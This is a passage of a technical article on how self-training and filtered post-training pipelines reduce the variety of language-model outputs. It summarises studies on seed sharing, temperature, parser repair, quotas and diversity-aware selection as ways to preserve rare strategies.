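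The paper makes different predictions for GRPO and DPO. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with its group's average, should keep the ratio between correct solutions the same, apart from drift. In the simulation, GRPO typically settled on one solution after about 4,700 updates with batches of 16, but had not done so after 5,000 updates with batches of 64. The drift formula predicts this effect of sample size. DPO should make correct solutions more equal in probability, but Wu and colleagues measured a decline in variety with DPO, so the theory leaves out something that matters in real models.

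This kind of concentration could help explain why Wu and colleagues' models lost variety when their filter checked only the answer. It applies less directly to the original STaR method, which restarted training every round and already favoured common solutions by always choosing the most likely next word.

### Random draws that repeat

The drift formula assumes that survivors are independent, but a software setting can make them dependent. A seed is a number that determines which random numbers a program uses. Liu and Han found that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives every request in a batch the same random numbers if the developer sets one seed for the batch.

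To pick each word fragment, vLLM gives every fragment in the vocabulary a random draw and chooses the one with the highest ratio of probability to draw. A fragment with probability $p$ and a draw of $x$ wins with probability

$$e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

A fragment with a probability of 5% and a lucky draw of 0.01 is chosen 83% of the time. Since all requests share the draw, the same fragment appears at the same position in many unrelated responses. If training on these responses raises the fragment's probability to 20% and the next round repeats the draw, the fragment is chosen 96% of the time.

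Liu and Han tested this by having small models continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia. A quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those. They repeated this for three rounds. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were distinct at the start and after round three.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
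| One for all requests, the same every round | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One for all requests, new every round | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| One per request, the same every round | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| One per request, new every round | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Variety collapsed only when requests shared the same random draws and those draws were repeated every round. In that case, a single phrase appeared in at least 99% of the responses from both models by round three. The same quality filter ran in all four cases, so it can't explain the difference. Random draws normally favour different wording each time, but the repeated draws favoured the same wording in every round, so they acted like a selective filter.

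The damage also reached the model's weights. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed after round three, StableLM-2-1.6B recovered most of its variety, but 46% of its responses still opened with the dominant phrase. The effect did not appear when they sampled with less randomness, at a temperature of 0.7 rather than 1.0.

An auditor can look for this fault before training. With a shared seed, 6% to 9% of responses from five of the models began with the same three words as another response, compared with at most 0.3% with separate seeds. Data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse in Gemma-2-27B showed a similar pattern of copies, so some published results may overstate how quickly ordinary self-training causes collapse.

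Separate seeds didn't make self-training safe. Five of the eight models still drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds, even though their share of distinct four-word sequences stayed high.

### A steady count can hide a loss

A style's share can also stay the same while its most typical examples become rarer. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports this in a generator of small images of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The experiment added random changes to some generated images before the next round. These changes moved images of other items into the "bag" category and moved typical bags away from its centre.

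The same could happen with text. Suppose 10% of a model's responses contain a table both before and after five rounds. At first, the tables organise comparisons, but later most of them repeat a sentence or two from the surrounding prose. An auditor would find this loss by labelling how the responses use tables, but not by counting them.

Zhang and colleagues also forecast such losses without running every round. They train many models for a single round on sets with different numbers of rare examples and record how often each model produces the rare type. They then combine these results with the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples in the next training set. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that the typical examples will be below half their original share after six rounds.

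For nine of ten simple generators of two-dimensional points, the forecasts missed the observed failure rate by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because its response to its training data changed from round to round. The forecasts may often be inaccurate for self-trained language models for the same reason, especially when a model filters its own outputs and the filtering standard changes. The study did not test language models, and its main experiments used training sets of only 128 examples.

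### Why some loops improve and others collapse

Experiments that report collapse often differ from practical self-training in several ways at once. According to *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru et al., 2026), these experiments usually let small models generate text freely and measure how well the models still predict the original data. Studies that report improvement tend to use stronger models with carefully designed prompts or filters, and to test them on useful tasks.

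To separate these factors, the researchers trained capable models on their own text in a simple loop. They started with OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, partway through their original training, and ran three rounds of a billion tokens each. The models generated the text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

Performance fell slightly in every setting. With no opening text, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6, and the larger model's from 65.3 to 63.6. Perplexity on the original training data was also worse after three rounds, although the larger model's improved in the first round. When the researchers trained the models on the same amount of real text instead, the smaller model improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3, so the training settings alone don't explain the decline.

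Nakamura and colleagues tried a perplexity filter for one round on the smaller model. Keeping the least predictable, middle or most predictable third of the text gave scores of 59.5 to 59.9, none above the starting score. They also found no consistent link between performance and the variety of the generated text. But they measured variety by the average distance between embeddings, which can miss the loss of a style or strategy.

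They conclude that when self-training succeeds, the gains come from the human design of the pipeline rather than from the model alone. This is plausible, but they did not test an outside verifier or a designed pipeline, so the experiment shows only that the simple loop failed. Some outside checks are also not enough, since Song, Cai and Zhao's code models declined even when a compiler rejected invalid Python programs.

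The comparison with post-training is weaker still, because many of the theorems describe what happens after unlimited rounds, while post-training usually runs for only a few. With 40 independent survivors in each round, drift leaves 93% of the variety after three rounds. Running only a few rounds gives less protection against a ranking filter, which in the earlier best-of-four example cut a style from 10% of responses to 0.03% in three rounds.

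Post-training also tends to use a fixed set of prompts, many of them written by people. These keep the range of topics from shrinking, since the model still receives questions about geometry even if it rarely writes about geometry on its own. The OLMo-2 experiment offers some support for this. After three rounds, GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's text to original training text in 12.9% of comparisons when the model had continued 64 real tokens, and in 1.4% when it had been given none. But the answers to a fixed question can still converge on one layout or method.

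Filtered self-training can also differ from model collapse in having an outside verifier. Zenil and colleagues point out that a chess program can generate nearly all of its training games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. A maths answer key provides a similar check on a language model's answers, but it doesn't protect variety among the correct ones.

Restarting from the base model each round resets the weights, but losses of diversity can still carry over through the training data. Liu and Han restarted every round, and repeated draws still came to dominate the text within three rounds.

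## Changing the pipeline to keep more variety

A developer can keep more variety by changing how the model generates candidates, what the filters reject, which accepted candidates enter the training set, or what carries over between rounds. Researchers have tested several changes to generation and selection, but they have tested changes to the filters much less, so developers who change the filters have to rely on calculation and an audit of their own pipeline.

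### Asking for different strategies

Giving every request its own random seed takes no extra compute and prevents the repeated draws that made Liu and Han's models converge. But independent samples can still miss rare methods. If a model uses a method in 2% of its solutions, four independent samples include it 8% of the time, and 64 include it 73% of the time.

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had a model list approaches to a problem before solving it. For the odd-number problem, the list might contain pairing the ends, multiplying the average and subtracting the even numbers, where ordinary sampling might produce pairing three times. They compared two ways of generating the list. With Verbalized Sampling, a method from the paper that traced narrowing to typicality bias, the model lists several approaches and estimates a probability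 for each. With GROOT, the model writes a decision tree of ways to tackle the problem and picks separate paths through it, so any two approaches differ in at least one decision. The pipeline then gives each approach back to the model with the original problem and a hidden instruction to reason as if it had thought of the approach itself. The pipeline discards responses that mention the instruction.

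The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and competitive programming problems. The researchers trained only on the 1,833 problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, ordinary sampling solved 42 of these at least once, while GROOT solved 155. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of responses. They tested the copies on equally hard problems from two other collections, without giving them any list of approaches.

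| Training data | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| Correct answers from 4 GROOT samples | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| Correct answers from 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect answers from 4 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Incorrect answers from 4 GROOT samples | 1.1% | 12.8% |
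| Incorrect answers from 4 Verbalized Sampling samples | 1.1% | 14.8% |

The 64 ordinary samples produced 749 correct training examples, while GROOT produced 220 and Verbalized Sampling 194, so the better results didn't come from more data. Doubling the strategic samples from four to eight per problem didn't help.

Surprisingly, training on wrong programs from strategic sampling worked better than training on correct programs from ordinary sampling. The wrong sets were much larger, with up to about 7,100 examples each, because the model fails most of these problems. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, though, since taking four ordinary samples per problem gave a wrong set of about the same size, and training on it barely helped. A wrong program can still contain a suitable algorithm with a mistake in one line, and the wrong answers cover nearly all of the 1,833 problems, while GROOT's correct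 answers cover only 155. Correctness still mattered, since keeping only correct answers raised pass@64 by 2.7 points with either method.

These results come from problems that the model almost never solved, where a correctness filter leaves very little to learn from, so they don't mean that a pipeline can drop its answer check. On a problem the model solves half the time, a developer has plenty of correct solutions and no obvious reason to train on wrong ones.

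Longer reasoning may also explain some of the gain. An 8,000-token limit cut off 28% of responses from the GROOT model and 33% from the Verbalized Sampling model, compared with about 3% from the original. Gurung and colleagues gave every model the same number of attempts, but the strategically trained models probably wrote more in each one. The study measured the trained models' success but didn't count the strategies in their output, so it doesn't show directly that their solutions became more varied.

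On the full versions of the two test collections, which include easier problems, pass@64 rose from 34.3% to 40.9% with GROOT and 42.0% with Verbalized Sampling. Pass@1 fell from 21.8% to 20.6% and 20.9%, respectively. The cut-off responses probably caused this drop, because with a limit of 16,000 tokens both models did slightly better at pass@1 than a model trained on ordinary samples. Both methods require about 25% more generation per problem to produce the lists, and the trained models write longer responses.

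A second model, Nemotron3 Nano, showed the same pattern. Its pass@64 on hard problems rose from 9.8% to about 20% with either GROOT or Verbalized Sampling, compared with at most 14.9% with ordinary samples. But after reinforcement learning, the Nemotron model trained on four ordinary samples caught up, scoring 33.3% against 31.0% for GROOT and 33.6% for Verbalized Sampling. For Qwen, the strategic models kept their lead.

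The approach also helped with planning the next passage of a story, where no program can check the answer. The researchers scored each plan by how much easier it made the real passage to predict. At least one of 32 plans from the Verbalized Sampling model improved predictability by 15% or more for 4.1% of passages, compared with 2.0% for the original model and 2.1% for the ordinarily trained model.

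These results come from one round of training. A model that has narrowed over several rounds might also list fewer distinct approaches, but nobody has tested this yet. The lists can fail even in the first round if the model describes one method in several ways or proposes methods that can't work. Filters can also undo the gain. With the four-filter stack from the earlier example, a style would have to make up 18% of the acceptable candidates to be 10% of those that pass all four filters.

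### Why a higher temperature is not a substitute

Raising the temperature is a simpler way to get more varied samples. At temperature $T$, a word with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a solution's method depends on one early word, and the model chooses the rarer method 10% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases this to 19%, but it also makes errors more likely in every later word. If each of the next 100 words has a 1% chance of being an error at temperature 1, the chance of writing all 100 without an error falls from 37% to 1% at temperature 1.5.

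Gurung and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.85 to 1.5 increased the number of training problems solved with four ordinary samples from 42 to 64, but at 2.5 the number fell to 34. Even at the best temperature, training on the correct answers from 64 samples per problem gave a pass@64 of only 7.9%, about half of what GROOT reached with four samples per problem.

Strategic sampling lets a developer set separate temperatures for the list and the solutions. Raising the temperature of GROOT's list from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the average number of problems solved from 146 to 169, but raising the temperature of the solutions above 1.0 reduced it. These results fit the calculation, since an unusual word can lead to a new method when it appears in a plan but often breaks a program.

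In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested temperatures from 0.3 to 2.0 on translation and recommend values between 0.7 and 1.0. This is compatible with the optimum of 1.5 for programming because their method rewards agreement. It samples many translations, keeps the largest cluster of similar ones, and trains the model to prefer the translation closest to the others in that cluster. Higher temperatures break up the clusters. On programming problems, one unusual sample that passes the tests is enough, so more randomness is worth some broken programs. Neither study supports relying on temperature alone.

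### Repairing parsers and normalising format

When a parser rejects correct answers, the developer can make it compare values instead of symbols, so that 0.028672 matches 448/15625. The developer can also make it look for answers outside the box, so that Solution 8, which gave its answer in a closing sentence, would pass.

A more lenient parser will also accept more wrong answers. For example, it might take the last number in "I first got 98, but it should be 100, not 110" and read the answer as 110 instead of 100. Suppose a strict parser accepts 90% of correct answers and 0.2% of wrong ones, while a more lenient one accepts 99% and 2%. Out of 10,000 responses, the number of correct and wrong answers each parser accepts depends on how hard the problems are.

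| | Half of responses correct | 5% of responses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict parser accepts | 4,500 correct, 10 wrong | 450 correct, 19 wrong |
| Repaired parser accepts | 4,950 correct, 100 wrong | 495 correct, 190 wrong |
| Wrong share with repaired parser | 2% | 28% |

The repair works well on the easier problems, but on the hard ones it adds 171 wrong answers and only 45 correct ones. A developer should therefore check a sample of the newly accepted responses, with a separate sample for hard prompts, instead of relying on the parser's overall accuracy. Sending only the rejected responses to a slower checker saves time.

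Normalising means correcting a response's format instead of rejecting it. For example, a program could add a final line to Solution 8 that gives 100 in a box. The training set then keeps the subtraction method, and the model still learns to box its answers. DeepSeek's developers could have moved code blocks into an appendix to the reasoning, or replaced them with a description, instead of dropping the responses that contained them.

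Adding a line is safe if the parser found the right answer. Rewriting a whole response with a language model is riskier, because the rewriter may put every solution into its own style or repair a faulty argument, in which case the training example no longer shows what the original model did. The developer can limit these risks by editing only the part that breaks the rule and checking that the equations and final answer haven't changed.

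### Using weights in place of style limits

A length limit discards a response that is even one word too long. The pipeline could instead keep the response at a lower weight, so that it counts for less during fine-tuning. In the earlier example, a 300-word limit reduced proofs by cases from 20% of correct proofs to 7.3%. If longer proofs counted half as much instead of being discarded, the weighted share of proofs by cases would be 14.2%.

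A weight below 1 still favours the common style every round. If the model reproduced the weighted shares and the lengths within each method didn't change, proofs by cases would fall to 3.1% after five rounds. With the cap, they would almost disappear. Weighting therefore only slows the loss, and the developer still has to correct the share later or choose a milder weight.

Giving responses lower weights instead of removing them also keeps some that a strict limit was meant to exclude. A response that repeats a paragraph until it reaches the token limit shouldn't be kept at half weight. The pipeline can still remove unfinished responses and wrong answers, and use weights only for features that a competent person might accept, such as a long explanation or an unusual layout.

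### Removing filters that add no quality

The audit shows which filters reject many acceptable responses and few bad ones. Before removing such a filter, the developer can test whether it improves quality by training two models on the same number of examples, one with the filter and one without it.

Whether a filter helps can depend on the model. Jiang and colleagues tested their method without the step that discards every response outside the largest cluster. Results stayed the same or improved slightly for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but got worse for a Llama model with one billion. The researchers suggest that the Llama model produced more off-topic responses, which the step removed. For the Qwen model, the step discarded unusual translations without any clear benefit.

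A filter that looks useless in the first round may become necessary later. Mitchell's unfiltered model got stuck in long repetitions only after training on its own text for several rounds. The developer can keep running a filter without enforcing it, rather than deleting it, and record which responses it would have rejected. If those responses start to get worse, the developer can enforce the filter again.

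### Caps and duplicates

A cap on the number of responses per prompt, like Singh and colleagues' limit of ten, doesn't by itself make the chosen responses varied. If 20 responses to a prompt pass the filters and one of them uses a rare strategy, a random choice of three includes it 15% of the time. Choosing the three with the highest scores may include it even less often if the scores favour the common strategy.

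Ju and colleagues varied the number of solutions per problem in a training set of 300 examples. The solutions came from an existing dataset, not from the model being trained, and were chosen to differ as much as possible in strategy. On hard competition problems, pass@16 was 77.4% with one random solution per problem, 78.0% with two chosen solutions, 79.3% with three, 79.1% with four and 78.5% with five. The benefit probably peaked at three because more solutions per problem meant fewer problems. The differences are small, so the best number for another pipeline could easily be two or five.

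Removing near-duplicates can help or hurt a rare strategy, depending on what counts as a duplicate. Suppose 90 solutions use a common method in 90 different wordings, and ten use a rare method in nearly the same words. Removing duplicates by wording leaves 90 common solutions and one rare one, so the rare share falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the common solutions all make the same calculation, keeping one solution per calculation would instead leave one common solution and one rare one. Before running either rule on a training set, the developer should check which responses it removes from the labelled sample.

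### Restoring a rare style's share

A quota sets a style's share of the training set directly. The four-filter stack keeps about 7,331 common and 410 rare responses from 10,000 acceptable candidates, which lowers the rare share from 10% to 5.3%. The developer can restore the original share in several ways.

| Method | Common responses | Rare responses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop common responses at random | 3,690 | 410 | Loses about 3,640 usable examples |
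| Weight rare responses by 1.99 | 7,331 | 410, counted as about 815 | The same rare examples count twice |
| Generate more candidates | 7,331 | About 815 | About 9,900 more acceptable candidates |

The weight comes from requiring nine common responses for every rare one:

$$w = \frac{7{,}331}{9 \times 410} \approx 1.99$$

Weighting rare examples takes the least work when there are hundreds of them. When there are only four, a large weight makes the model memorise them, so generating more is safer. Dropping common responses makes sense if the pipeline has more data than it can train on.

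Neither dropping nor weighting brings back the rare responses that the filters rejected. If a length limit removed the longest proofs by cases, doubling the weight of the shorter ones left only trains the model more on short proofs. Proofs by cases return to their normal share of the data, but the long ones are still missing. Fixing the filter avoids this, so quotas work best for losses that remain after the developer has fixed the filters.

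Quotas also depend on accurate labels. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every rare response but mislabels 5% of the common ones as rare. Among the responses that pass the filters, it labels about 367 common responses as rare, along with the 410 that really are rare. The measured rare share is then 10%, so a quota of 10% changes nothing, although the real share is still 5.3%.

The developer has to recalculate the weight every round. If the model learns to pass the filters after round one, the share of rare responses no longer falls, and applying the weight of 1.99 again would raise that share from 10% to 18%. If there are too few acceptable rare responses to fill a quota, it is better to leave it unfilled and generate more for the next round than to accept bad ones.

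### Selecting for quality and variety together

Unlike a quota, selection by distance doesn't require anyone to name the styles in advance, because a program repeatedly adds the response that differs most from those it has already chosen. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, used this method in up to six rounds of self-training on mathematics. For each problem, their Mistral-7B model generated 10 or 50 solutions, and they trained it with DPO on up to five pairs of correct and incorrect ones.

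Choosing solutions for variety alone reduced accuracy, which Qin and colleagues attribute to low-quality outliers. They therefore removed solutions with unusual embeddings before choosing the most varied of the rest. In some runs they also kept candidates from all earlier rounds. The table gives results from each method's most accurate round, with 50 solutions per problem. A higher distinct-n means more varied wording among correct solutions.

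| Method | Distinct-n, school problems | pass@50, school problems | Distinct-n, competition problems | pass@50, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 0.309 | 97.5% | 0.612 | 60.6% |
| Earlier candidates kept | 0.348 | 97.4% | 0.635 | 60.6% |
| Varied selection | 0.440 | 97.6% | 0.694 | 59.4% |
| Both | 0.448 | 97.2% | 0.692 | 58.6% |

Varied selection accounts for most of the gain in variety. Accuracy with one attempt hardly changed on the school problems and, with both changes, rose from 18.6% to 19.4% on the competition problems. The selection program used distinct-n and embedding distance, so those scores were likely to improve, but the number of different equation sequences on the school problems also rose. The extra variety didn't help the model solve more problems in 50 attempts, and pass@50 on the competition problems was two points lower.

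Generating more solutions increases variety only if the pipeline selects for different ones. With ordinary selection, going from ten solutions per problem to 50 made the model less varied, lowering distinct-n on the school problems from 0.345 to 0.309.

Removing outliers may discard correct solutions that use a rare method, because their embeddings can be far from the rest. A pipeline with a reliable answer check could skip this step for correct solutions and filter out nonsense in other ways. The developer should at least label some of the outliers to see how many are good.

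A measure based on strategy should find better candidates than one based on wording. Ju and colleagues developed Reasoning Path Divergence, which uses a language model to summarise each solution in three to five steps. It matches each step of the solution with fewer steps to the most similar step of the other one and averages the distances. If the $m$ steps of the shorter summary have embeddings $a_i$ and those of the longer have embeddings $b_j$, then

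$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_j \left(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\right)$$

If one solution is a more detailed version of another, the pair gets a low score because every step of the shorter solution closely matches a step in the longer one. The pairs with the highest scores used different strategies 53% of the time, compared with 40% for pairs chosen by embeddings of the whole text. The remaining high-scoring pairs shared a strategy, often because there was no alternative. For 58% of the problems, all the solutions used the same basic strategy.

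Ju and colleagues used the measure to choose 100 problems with varied solutions, and three solutions to each. The model trained on these scored an average of 2.8 points higher on pass@16 over three tests than a model trained on one random solution to each of 300 problems. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the choice of problems. On hard competition problems, choosing only the solutions by divergence raised pass@16 by 0.19 points over random choice, choosing only the problems raised it by 1.12, and choosing both raised it by 2.05. The 0.19-point gain is a single extra success across 134 problems and four test runs. So a developer who selects varied solutions to every prompt may gain little if most prompts have only one sensible method.

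*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) studied variety among problems. A model wrote new mathematics problems, and the researchers labelled each with the skills it required, such as algebra or the pigeonhole principle. They scored quality by difficulty, so a problem that the student model solved 20% of the time scored 0.8. Problems it solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time scored zero.

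Their most elaborate method combined a quota with a ranking filter. It gave each combination of skills a limited number of places, kept the highest-scoring problems in each, and used those to generate more. This produced the most varied problems, but the trained model reached only 44% on the MATH test, compared with 47% when the researchers generated variations of randomly chosen original problems. The ranking caused part of the gap. A problem with a wrong reference answer looks hard because the student rarely reaches that answer, so the method kept faulty problems and generated more from them. The method also produced fewer usable training examples.

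Selecting for both quality and variety worked better when the researchers did it once, on a finished pool of problems. Models trained on problems selected this way did best on both the MATH test and a harder competition at nearly every training size. Selecting for variety alone helped mainly with repeated sampling. With 96 attempts per problem on the harder competition, models trained on the varied selection solved 25% of problems, compared with 19% for random selection, but the advantage wasn't clear with fewer than 16 attempts. These results suggest that it's better to select for variety after generation, from candidates that an independent check has already approved, and not to let the same score decide what the model generates next.

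### Restarting, keeping earlier data and stopping

Restarting from the base model each round protects variety only if the fine-tuned model doesn't fully match the mix of styles in its training set. If it matches that mix exactly, its starting point makes no difference. Suppose instead that each round moves the model halfway from its starting point towards that mix. The table shows how a rare style that starts at 10% fares under the four-filter stack, with fixed pass rates and equally large training sets from each round.

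| Rare share of the model's output after round | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the latest model, newest data only | 7.6% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Continue from the latest model, keep all data | 7.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Restart from the base model, newest data only | 7.6% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Restart from the base model, keep all data | 7.6% | 7.2% | 7.1% |

Here restarting helps more than keeping data, but it also discards what the model learned in earlier rounds, unless the model can relearn it from the current training set. A model that moves only halfway towards the desired styles may also move only halfway towards better reasoning. The loss isn't always large, since restarts improved Singh and colleagues' results on one programming test.

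Keeping earlier data preserves strategies that the latest model no longer produces. Qin and colleagues compared keeping old solutions with generating more each round, so that both methods had the same number to choose from. Keeping old solutions gave more variety and needed 60 samples per problem over six rounds, compared with 210. However, keeping them without selecting for variety had mixed results, and with ten solutions per problem it slightly lowered distinct-n on competition problems.

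Old data also contains the weaker responses of earlier models, and filters may have removed the rare styles before the pipeline stored anything. A developer can avoid both problems by saving the unfiltered candidates from the original model and filtering them again whenever the filters improve. Storing the candidates is usually cheaper than regenerating them, and a model that has lost a strategy may no longer be able to generate candidates that use it.

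The remaining option is to stop training when coverage falls. Coverage is the range of problems the model can solve, or strategies it can produce, in a fixed number of samples. Before the first round, the developer chooses the test prompts, the number of samples, and the largest acceptable drop in coverage, then measures the model's starting coverage. The developer measures coverage again after every round and, if it has dropped too far, returns to the last model within the limit.

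Chance differences can trigger such a rule too early. Suppose that, out of 500 test problems, a new model solves 12 that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved. Pass@k has fallen by 1.6 percentage points, but the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the change could easily be noise. Repeating the test with new samples, or requiring a fall in two successive rounds, reduces false alarms.

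A stopping rule based only on pass@k may also never trigger. With ordinary selection, Qin and colleagues' model became less varied in every round while its pass@50 stayed about the same. The rule therefore also needs a direct measure of variety, such as the share of correct answers labelled with each strategy. No study here tested a stopping rule, so the limits are a matter of judgement. A developer could start with the drop expected from shrinking the training set at random, and investigate any drop that is clearly larger.

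### When uniformity is acceptable

Some tasks call for uniformity. If another program has to read the responses, they should all use the format it expects, and a developer has no reason to preserve other formats. A company may also want all its customer-service replies to have the same tone.

The developer can decide which forms to keep by asking who would lose something if a form disappeared. Nobody needs five ways to mark a final answer, but a reader who finds algebra hard may need a proof with a diagram. When users want different things, such as long or short explanations, the variety is worth keeping even if most of them prefer one kind.

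Even when a format is required, the pipeline should correct responses that don't follow it, rather than reject them, if some strategies produce such responses more often than others. If all strategies follow the format about equally often, rejection is harmless and simpler.

A uniform default style also does less harm if the model can still write differently on request. The developer can ask the original and trained models for a table, a proof by cases or a two-sentence answer, and compare how often each model succeeds. The test should include prompts outside the training task, because a model trained to number its steps in mathematics may start numbering the paragraphs of a story.
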